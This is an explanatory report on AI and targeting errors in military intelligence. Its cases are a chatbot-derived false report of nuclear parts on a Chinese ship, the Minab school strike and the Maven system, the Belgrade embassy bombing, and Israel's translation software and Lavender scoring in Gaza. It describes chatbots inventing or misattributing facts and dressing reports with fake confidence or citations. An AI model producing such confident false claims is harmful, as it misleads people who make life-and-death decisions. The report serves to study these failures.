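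- It reads about the pumps, takes account of the war and the destination, and concludes that the pumps are for enrichment. The facts are right and belong to this ship, but the inference is wrong.

People make the last mistake too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, but the tubes were for artillery rockets.

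The chatbot had open and classified material to combine, which makes a mix-up or a bad inference more likely than if it had answered from its training alone. Invention is still possible, since models also make up details when they are given documents. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", which may point slightly towards invention. But someone who learned that the "nuclear components" were dairy pumps might well use the same words, even if the error came from a mix-up or a bad inference.

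The retellings differ on what the chatbot was given. In Raw Story's version, the analyst asked it to analyse the manifest. Schuler refers to intelligence related to the manifest, and Feng to secret signals intelligence about it. The difference matters because an analyst can check an answer against a manifest line by line, while an intercepted conversation about one may be fragmentary and leave much more to inference.

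Brittiney V says the model erred because a prompt that mentions Iran, China and nuclear matters together will tilt the answer towards the most dramatic story. That is compatible with how language models choose likely words, but the newsletter presents it as fact when, without the prompt, it is only a guess.

The analyst's method was at fault whichever mistake the model made, because the analyst passed on a very serious claim without tracing it to a source. Officials later found the error by looking into the report, so a check was possible, at least for someone with their access. The analyst's failure to check is the best supported of the explanations, and the only one that doesn't depend on seeing the chat.

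It would be unfair to blame only the analyst. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. A memo quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* describes the aim of putting leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", at every level of classification. Yet according to Schuler's summary of CNN's reporting, the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying the models' output. It is also unclear from the accounts whether a supervisor read the report before it went out.

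### What the intelligence directives require

The United States has general standards for intelligence analysis, which apply however an analyst reaches a conclusion. The main ones are Intelligence Community Directive 203, on analytic standards, and Directive 206, on sourcing. The versions discussed here date from January 2015, well before analysts had chatbots.

Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. They must also explain how uncertain their main judgments are, keep those judgments separate from the underlying information, and consider alternatives. The directive also ties words to probabilities. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, for example, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Confidence is separate from probability, so an analyst may judge something likely but have low confidence in that judgment because the sources are limited.

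Directive 206 requires provenance. Analysts have to cite the sources behind their information and describe anything that affects how far a reader should trust them. For the invented shipment of pumps, a citation would help in each case, provided that somebody opened the source:

| What the model did | What the reader would find in the cited source |
|---|---|
| Invented centrifuge parts | No centrifuge parts |
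| Attached another ship's cargo | Centrifuge parts, but on another ship |
| Misjudged the pumps | Vacuum pumps for a dairy |

Directive 203 would add protection in the case of the misjudged pumps even if nobody opened the source. The analyst would have to write that the ship is carrying vacuum pumps, that they are probably meant for enrichment, and that they might be for a dairy. An officer who read that would be much more likely to ask for more intelligence before sending a boarding team.

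The analyst would also have to choose a word for the probability, and a chatbot's answer is a poor basis for choosing one when the claim is about something rare. Let p be the share of ships that carry nuclear components. Suppose that the chatbot flags all of these ships and also, by mistake, a share f of the others. The chance that a flagged ship really carries such components is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

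If one ship in 10,000 carries such components and the chatbot wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the chance that a flagged ship carries them is about 1%, which Directive 203 calls "almost no chance". If other intelligence had already narrowed the field to a group in which one ship in 100 carries them, the chance would be about 50%, or a "roughly even chance". These numbers are made up, but they show why a reader needs to know what grounds for suspicion the analyst had before asking the chatbot. The published accounts don't mention any such grounds.

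The directives may not have applied. They govern finished analysis, while raw reports from intelligence collectors follow other rules, and "standard intelligence report" could mean either. If the directives did apply, the duty to describe methods would seem to cover the use of a chatbot. The Pentagon also has its own principles for military AI. Schuler notes that they call for systems to be traceable and for personnel to exercise appropriate judgment over their use.

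Rules about what a report must contain are weaker when AI does the formatting, because a language model can add a source line or a phrase such as "we assess with high confidence" as easily as any other text. A report can then appear to meet both directives when nobody has done the work they require, and a citation that no one opens may only make a false claim more persuasive. The coverage doesn't indicate whether this report had a source line or a statement of confidence.

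### What four anonymous sources can support

CNN's four sources do not all vouch for every part of the story. In the passage that Slashdot reproduces, the attributions are:

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations |
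| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

The passage does not say how many people reported the discovery that AI was involved. Four people agree on the outline, so the whole episode is unlikely to be invented. Their agreement is weaker support for the details, since several of them may have learned of the episode from the same briefing, and any of them may have had a motive, such as wanting the military to adopt AI more slowly.

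The phrase "almost started a war" is one person's judgment. CNN wrote, more carefully, that any operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiralling into armed conflict. The size of that risk would depend partly on the ship's flag and owner, and Brittiney V notes that neither has been disclosed.

No official has confirmed or denied the account in any of this coverage. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, according to Schuler. Central Command did not immediately respond to questions about the incident, according to AFP's story in The Straits Times.

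All the retellings go back to CNN, so the number of outlets that carried the story adds no evidence. A few also introduced errors. The Jerusalem Post says an analyst at the special operations command discovered that the report was AI-generated, but in CNN's text the analyst wrote the report and officials made the discovery. Brittiney V counts a fifth source, apparently after misreading CNN's phrase "another source". According to the summary line above AFP's story, the analyst misidentified the cargo, but according to the story itself, the chatbot did. People also attach true details to the wrong person, and there is no sign that AI caused any of these errors.

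Feng reports that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. If the analyst pasted secret intercepts into a public chatbot, that was a serious security breach as well as an analytic failure. If the chatbot ran on a classified network, the military had presumably approved it for work with secret material. Commercial and government chatbots may not differ much in quality. Brittiney V quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Without the model's name and version, outsiders cannot repeat the query or test whether a newer model would avoid the mistake.

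According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, but the article gives no examples, dates or numbers. The same sources warned that the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying and selecting targets. The Jerusalem Post, also citing CNN, reports that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. If one command tightened its checks after a false report like this one, it would have no standard procedure to pass on to the others.

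## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. A US intelligence database still listed the building as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for about ten years. An American analyst had noticed the changes to the site in 2019, but nobody corrected the database. In the case of the Chinese ship, by contrast, officials checked the intelligence before anyone boarded.

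### The attack

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, according to UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, an article on the website of an Argentine defence university. The Guard is an Iranian military force separate from the regular army. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first missile hit, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents to come and collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

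Just Security counts three missiles. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted two direct hits on the school and seven detonation points across the school and the base. The counts may be compatible, because Just Security thinks the third missile probably landed close by.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, worked out where someone had filmed a Tomahawk cruise missile diving into the neighbouring base. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that on 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had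 "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The United States has still not formally accepted responsibility.

There is no final count of the dead, and the highest figures are the earliest. In March, Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the United Nations gave the same number, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). A September Associated Press story in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, attributes a figure of 168 to state media. Shalev reports that Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, counted 156 dead and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Shalev also gives Taheri's breakdown: 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician.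 These add up to 155, one short of his total. The UN mission puts the toll at 156 or more.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been inside the naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the school and the base, and the watchtowers came down. The school gained three entrances for the public, markings for sports on its asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Just Security cites *The New York Times* for these details, which the newspaper checked against satellite images. The school also had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

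The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies US commands with military intelligence, kept the old label. Officers at Central Command then used its outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to a preliminary finding that *The New York Times* reported and Futurism relayed. *The New York Times* (2026) adds that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the agency, which had focused on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea.

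The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, describes the database, MIDB, as a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the military's target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

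The analyst who spotted the changes in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to MIDB, so the note never reached the commanders. *Bloomberg* reported the same failure in September, according to Kalinin's (2026) article *Провал разведки и технологий* in the Ukrainian magazine *Focus*.

Old satellite images are a less convincing explanation. The Decoder cites a report that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), another summary of *Bloomberg*'s investigation, reports that an image from 2018 already showed bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, a careful look at the old images might have been enough to identify the school. Newer images would not have helped unless somebody compared them with the database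 entry.

The military had several more chances to make that comparison. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) describes how the military normally handles a fixed site like the base. Analysts select it in advance and add it to a list that Central Command has built up over decades, and military lawyers examine the list. Reviewers look at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for image-analysis software (computer vision) to compare old and new pictures in detail.

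| Safeguard | What happened in Minab | According to |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated reviews of the building | Nobody updated the database | The Decoder |
| Vetting of the intelligence behind a target, which is optional | Unclear whether Central Command did it | The Decoder |
| Computer comparison of old and new images | Unclear whether anyone asked for it | Albergotti |
| Review by staff who work to reduce civilian harm | None of them looked at the site | Erfan |

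A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping the optional vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The missing review by civilian-harm staff is easier to explain, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts of roughly 90% to such teams across the Pentagon, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

Safeguards also add less protection when they rely on the same data. Five independent checks that each catch 80% of errors would together miss about one error in 3,000. If all five start from the same database entry, they may be hardly better than one. In the lawyers' review, for example, Just Security points out that a lawyer who relied on the Defense Intelligence Agency's label would not have found the mistake, because the target was recorded as a naval building.

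### What Maven does

Central Command planned its strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System, which does several jobs:

- **Collecting data.** Maven draws on more than 150 sources, according to Kalinin. They include radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications, which it combines into one picture of the battlefield, as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, explains in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.
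- **Finding objects in images.** This is the job of computer vision. In February 2024 a Central Command official said that such algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, calls it the first such public statement by the US military about individual strikes.
- **Reading documents.** Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan relevant documents and summarise them.
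- **Planning strikes.** Maven can suggest targets, help rank them and propose which unit should attack, from what direction and with which munitions. Albergotti writes that officers click and drag items on a screen and finish in minutes work that used to take hours or days.

The building's military label came from the database, so Maven would have received it with the other data. As with the *Alder*'s entry in the ship register, software could repeat the false label without malfunctioning, and the result would still be a plan to bomb a school.

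The identification in Minab came from a database, so the known weaknesses of Maven's computer vision have little to do with this case. Air Force Times cites old Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects in pictures about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time.

### The dispute over AI's part

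Claude came under suspicion partly because Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time. Accounts of what Claude did differ. Albergotti writes that it summarised documents. The New York Times writes that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder writes that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A point of interest may become a suggested target once Maven ranks it, or the figure may cover all of Maven's suggestions, not just Claude's.

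There is no public report that Claude proposed the school, summarised a document about it or produced a false statement about it, so nothing known so far points to a hallucination or a context-mixing error. This doesn't rule out an error by Claude, because the military hasn't released Maven's records of the strike. Officials examined whether an AI model was to blame, and according to Just Security they have called an error by an AI targeting system unlikely.

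Albergotti's sources, including former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the base in Minab was a fixed target that had probably been on the list for a long time. Albergotti himself argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also faults the Defense Department rather than AI. It cites a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians after the military misidentified them.

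*Bloomberg*'s investigation, published in September, gave AI a larger role. Citing officials who had worked on the Pentagon's unpublished review, it listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. According to Erfan's and Kalinin's summaries, the specific complaint was that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't. That is different from Maven choosing the school. Erfan's headline, in which the Pentagon "blames AI", is much stronger than the findings in the article.

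Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to Particle News, Cooper said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets but that humans approved the strike.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People made the database entry, failed to update it and, it seems, approved the attack. Some of them may also have relied on Maven for a check it did not make, which would be automation bias. Human approval of the strike offers little reassurance, because the people who gave it apparently saw the same false label.

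The military was using Maven at the time, and Maven gave no warning of the error that Albergotti argues AI could have caught. A program that can search the internet or compare satellite images will help only if someone has set it to do so for every target.

The main unresolved factual question is whether anyone skipped or shortened a check because they trusted Maven. *Bloomberg*'s sources are better placed to know than Albergotti's because they worked on the review, but they are also anonymous. Just Security raises the related possibility that Maven took in the old label without verifying it, in which case the software did not create the error but may have given it "a false aura of analytical confidence". The standard report format may have done the same for the claim about the Chinese ship's cargo.

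### How speed makes a stale record deadlier

On the public evidence, the known error is an outdated record. Such records caused mistaken strikes long before Maven existed, but fast software can increase the deaths they cause.

Suppose that 0.1% of military buildings pass into civilian use each year. If nobody has checked an entry for t years, the chance that it is out of date is

1 − 0.999ᵗ,

which comes to about 1% after ten years. A list of 1,000 such entries would contain about ten civilian buildings. If analysts had checked every entry within the past year, it would contain about one. The 0.1% is an invented figure, and the true share is unknown.

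The number of bad entries doesn't depend on how fast the military works through the list. At 50 targets a day, the 1,000 strikes would take 20 days and could still hit the same ten buildings. But a slower campaign gives commanders more time to discover a mistake before they repeat it. If the ten bad entries were scattered at random, the first would come up, on average, at about the 91st target. If commanders then needed six hours to discover the mistake and stop, they would carry out about 12 more strikes at 50 targets a day. At 1,000 a day they would carry out 250, which would probably include two or three more of the bad entries.

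US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Erfan. They would still have had to work out that the database was the cause before they could tell which other targets to hold back.

Speed also reduces the time available for each review. Central Command would need 42 people working 12 hours a day to spend one hour on each of 1,000 targets during the last 48 hours before an attack. If hurried reviewers caught 50% of the ten bad entries instead of 80%, five would remain instead of two.

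Software can speed up checking too. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for a person to examine. Such a program could go through a long target list overnight, which no team of analysts could do. As far as anyone has reported, Maven had made planning faster by February, but checks of this kind had not kept up.

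### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Just Security cites the bombing as an example of the danger of old target data, because the United States reportedly relied on an outdated map.

The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency on a nearby street. Officers at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had its address but used a crude method to locate it on a map, and picked out the Chinese embassy instead. China had moved its embassy there in 1996. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress in July 1999 that none of the databases the military used to check targets had the new location, and that no stage of the review caught the mistake. One intelligence officer raised doubts before the attack, but it went ahead. The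 Chinese government rejected the American explanation.

In Belgrade, people first attached the arms agency's address to another building, which would count as a wrong-object error if a model had done it. The out-of-date databases then did not reveal the mistake. In Minab, by contrast, the out-of-date record itself seems to have made the school a target. In both cases, someone in American intelligence had noticed a problem, but the information did not reach the people who could have stopped the strike.

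The Belgrade bombing is good evidence that this kind of mistake does not require AI. It also limits how far speed can explain such mistakes. NATO's campaign lasted 78 days, and the arms agency was the only target the CIA nominated, so the CIA was not overloaded with targets to check. A slower campaign in Iran would have given reviewers more time, but they would still have needed a reason to doubt the entry.

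### The inquiries

The UN mission, a panel of three independent experts, published its findings on 17 September 2026. It interviewed 73 people for a wider report on Iran and also used satellite images, videos and analysis of the weapons. Its evidence has large gaps. In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that the mission could not enter Iran. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

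The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or blast damage from the attack on the base. It did not conclude that US forces knew the building was a school, although some coverage says the US intentionally targeted the school.

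The mission found that the attackers had been reckless because they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting something civilian and attacked without adequate checks. It described this failure as "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission also notes that credible civil society groups considered poor verification, including reliance on outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation for the strike.

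Before the mission reported, Just Security was more doubtful that the strike was a war crime. It argued that the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and that an error from old database entries falls well short of that. It described a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law as more realistic because a prosecutor would not have to prove intent to hit a school.

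The disagreement is partly about whether recklessness is legally enough and partly about what the officers knew. An officer who trusted the label had no particular reason to suspect a school at that address. But the US military as an institution had known for years that its target data was often old, so the strike is harder to describe as an unforeseeable accident.

According to the mission's report, as described in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, the old label may not have been the only reason for the strike. The site might have been on a target list for years and been given higher priority when the tip arrived, or the tip might have come first and seemed credible because the database listed the building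 as military. In either case, a correct label would have mattered, because planners would have had to consider the children inside.

The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. In June, Trump had said that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose.

No release of the Pentagon's own inquiry had been reported by early December. A preliminary version had attributed the strike to a "targeting error" by 11 March, as Turse (2026) describes in *Pentagon Report*. The fuller investigation that began that month included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 10 July, Mabourakh (2026), in *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done*, accused the administration of withholding a finished report. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from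 probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded its release three days later. In September a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation, while officials told *Bloomberg* that the report had been nearly complete for months.

### Changes to Maven and to target review

The military changed its procedures without waiting for the report. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on *Bloomberg*'s reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity around potential targets and has tightened its rules for reviewing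 and updating planned targets before a strike.

Erfan treats Palantir's part in this as fixing the gap that investigators described. That may be right, though a company can improve a product without having been at fault. Staff who expected Maven to catch old intelligence in February would have better grounds to expect it now.

Checks like these could save analysts a great deal of work. If ten of 1,000 entries were out of date, and the software flagged nine of them along with 5% of the valid ones, analysts would have about 59 alerts to look into instead of 1,000 entries. The tenth outdated entry would get through, and reviewers might trust it more because Maven had not flagged it. There are no public figures for how often the actual software misses a school or raises a false alarm.

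If the new checks use language models, which is unclear from the published descriptions, they could also introduce errors that the old process did not have. For example, a model might find the website of a school in Minab, link it to the wrong building, and clear the school's actual building for attack.

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes. They also acknowledge that it cannot correct the authoritative databases. If Maven flags a building as a probable school, a person still has to change the database entry. Until then, any other command or program that uses the database will get the old label, and the warning will stay in Maven, much as the analyst's note stayed in a separate tool after 2019.

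## Wrong words and wrong names in Israeli targeting in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers have described mistakes about people in Gaza, such as what they meant on the phone or who was using it. Some came from translation software and others from Lavender, a program that scored residents by how likely they were to be militants. Most of the evidence is anonymous testimony, and the Israeli military disputes much of it.

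### The payment and the exam list

Israel went to war in Gaza after Hamas, the armed group that ruled the territory, attacked on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages. In February 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation into the Israeli military's use of American commercial AI in that war. An intelligence officer told its reporters that the military uses Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages, and can cross-check the results with its own targeting systems.

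One officer had seen targeting mistakes based on bad machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. In his example, the software mistranslated an Arabic word that means both "payment" and the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The article doesn't print the word, but it may come from the root *q-b-ḍ*, which gives Arabic words for both a grip and receiving money. The person verifying the translation missed the error at first, but the officer, who was there by chance, caught it. He said people who had talked about payments could otherwise have ended up on target lists.

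The software chose the wrong meaning rather than inventing one, and the rest of the conversation would normally show which meaning applies. But a reader of the Hebrew sees only a mention of a weapon, with no sign that the Arabic was ambiguous. People also talk about payments far more often than grenade launchers, so even a low error rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones, as with a chatbot that looks for rare nuclear cargoes.

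The same officer described a second error. A spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic was attached to several people's files. It was an exam list with at least 1,000 names from one area of Gaza, and the system had misidentified the high school students on it as potential militants. The officer said the files contained no other incriminating evidence, and that people could have been wrongly flagged if he hadn't caught the mistake. The article doesn't explain how he noticed it, or whether the people at risk were the few whose files contained the list or all the students on it. Anyone who could read Arabic and opened the spreadsheet would have had a good chance of seeing what it was. The mistranslation was harder to catch, because officers have to take an extra step to listen to the original audio.

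He is the only source for both errors, and he described both as near misses. He caught both, one of them by chance, but that isn't reassuring because nobody could report errors that went unnoticed.

It is not known which program mistranslated the word. The Associated Press reviewed Microsoft records that showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI models, but not which ones. OpenAI has acknowledged that its model Whisper, which transcribes and translates speech, can make up text that no one said, including violent rhetoric. A hallucination like this would be dangerous in the transcript of an intercepted call, but the investigation reports no such case from Gaza.

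AI may have played a part in a mistaken Israeli air strike in southern Lebanon in November 2023. The strike hit a car and killed three sisters, aged 10, 12 and 14, and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer said that AI had probably pinpointed a residence, and that the error could have happened at any point. The military denied using AI systems during the strike but refused to say whether AI had helped select the target.

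The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Tech-Enabled AI Errors Lead to Wrongful Killings in Gaza and Lebanon* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that faulty translations and misidentification led to wrongful targeting, including of high school students, and to civilian casualties. But the officer had described catching the error about the students, and nobody had linked the deaths in Lebanon to a translation. The summary itself appears to contain a context-mixing error, combining these events and attributing real deaths to a cause that the investigation doesn't give.

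### How Lavender scored people

Lavender is a classifier, not a language model. It sorts people into suspected militants and everyone else by turning data about each person into a number, so it can't make up a sentence. But it can attach one person's data to another person, as a language model does when it merges two people with the same name.

Most of what the public knows about the program comes from +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation published jointly with the magazine's Hebrew sister site, Local Call. It draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. They described the process roughly as follows:

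1. The military gave Lavender data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a separate armed group.
2. The program learned which characteristics, or features, these people shared.
3. It looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
4. Officers set a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets.

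A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of features that a machine like Lavender could use, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. If Lavender used the last two, the war would have raised civilians' scores, because they were fleeing their homes and losing or sharing their phones.

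The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, because their communications resembled those of militants. It also marked residents who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

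The phone errors begin when a militant's phone changes hands but the record still links the number to the militant. The program then attributes the old owner's history to the new user. A language model that summarised intercepted calls using the same phone records would make the same mistake, even if it reported the words accurately.

Lavender's training data was also a problem. A source who had worked with the team that trained the system said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the data. A classifier trained that way will flag more people like them, and those flags will be counted as correct.

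### What a 10% error rate means

The army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Four of the sources said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people. If 10% of them were errors, the number wrongly marked was

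0.10 × 37,000 = 3,700.

If about 2.26 million residents were not militants, 3,700 errors would mean that Lavender wrongly flagged roughly one in 600 of them and correctly passed over more than 99.8%. The errors are still numerous because the program scored almost the whole population.

The 3,700 is a rough estimate. If the sample contained 400 people, the true error rate could be about 7% to 13% through chance alone, or 2,600 to 4,800 people. The threshold matters more than this sampling error. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number kept changing with the definition of an operative. On days without enough targets, officers lowered the threshold. People with lower scores should usually be misidentified more often. In a hypothetical example, a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, 10% of them wrongly, and a looser one adds 17,000 more, 30% of them wrongly. The list then contains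 7,100 errors, or 19%, although the test that justified using it found 10%.

The checkers identified errors by testing for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many civilians. If they counted civil defence workers as affiliated, more than 10% of the people marked would not have been fighters.

None of these figures is a count of deaths, because nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the military attacked. The officers' accounts of the timing are also hard to reconcile. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, which is about when the army reportedly approved the wider use of Lavender. Others described the list growing for weeks after that.

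The error rate also leaves out the other people in the house. Two sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender marked. Under the lower limit, a strike on a wrongly marked man could kill him and 15 others without killing any militants.

### Twenty seconds per person

Several sources said that, for junior militants, the army only required a check that Lavender's target was a man. Women do not serve in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, so the army assumed that if Lavender marked a woman, it had probably made a mistake. One source, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day, and that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". After this check, the army examined the expected civilian harm.

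Listening for a male voice would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife but not one he had given to his brother. Spending longer on this check would hardly have helped, because it doesn't establish whose voice it is. To catch the error, an officer would have needed other evidence of identity, such as a recording of the militant to compare with the new caller.

The older procedure was far too slow for a list of 37,000 targets. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer and one of the few named Israeli sources, told the Associated Press that a team of up to 20 people used to need a day or more to approve a single air strike. If each target took 20 people one day, the full list would occupy about 2,000 people every day for a year. One person spending 20 seconds on each target could get through it in 206 hours.

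Some officers defended the faster method. One thought it worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a fair point about soldiers' judgment after 7 October, but nobody has reported an error rate for officers working without Lavender to compare with the 10%. Even a reliable average error rate wouldn't show which people were listed by mistake.

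Mimran warned of automation bias, saying some people might be lazy and others "afraid to go against the machine". The officer who found the exam list worried that colleagues, some not yet 20, would jump to conclusions under pressure to find targets quickly.

### The military's reply

In a statement to *The Guardian*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that Hamas places its fighters and military assets among civilians.

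The IDF (2024) published a fuller account that June and last updated it in October 2026. According to the account, a trained analyst must identify every target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. Officers from other professions then give their assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing operational, policy, humanitarian and legal considerations. The procedures also require feasible precautions and a separate estimate of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike. The IDF also says that it regularly updates Lavender and verifies its data, that the tool reduces the risk of errors, and that a person's inclusion in it can't be the sole basis for an attack.

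| Question | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender do? | Scores people as likely militants | Organises and cross-references existing intelligence |
| Is its output a target list? | Officers had to treat it almost as an order | No, and it is not a list of confirmed operatives |
| Who identifies a target? | Lavender, followed by a check that the target is male | An analyst, after an independent examination |
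| How do officers weigh civilian deaths? | By a fixed limit for all junior militants | Individually for each strike |

The IDF's and the officers' accounts may conflict partly because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. The mistranslated word shows that errors can get through even when people follow the procedures. The military told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target, but in that case the person verifying the translation missed the mistake.

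The two sides can't both be right about what Lavender is, and some evidence favours the officers. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, who described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his unit ranks the results and sets a threshold, and that people make the final decisions. But that system was first used in 2021, and the magazine's sources said the army developed Lavender for the current war, so he may have been describing an earlier program.

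In 2025 an intelligence officer who had used Lavender told the Associated Press that it ranks people from 0 to 100, partly on their family ties and intercepted calls. This fits the earlier account, but the officers are anonymous, so he may also have been one of the magazine's six. The score is now fairly well supported. The 10% error rate, the 37,000 people and the 20-second check still rest on the 2024 testimony, and B. is the only source quoted on the 20 seconds.

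### What the suppliers did

In May 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it sold cloud and AI services, including translation, to the Israeli defence ministry. It said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it can't see what customers do on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds, so the reviews couldn't rule out such use.

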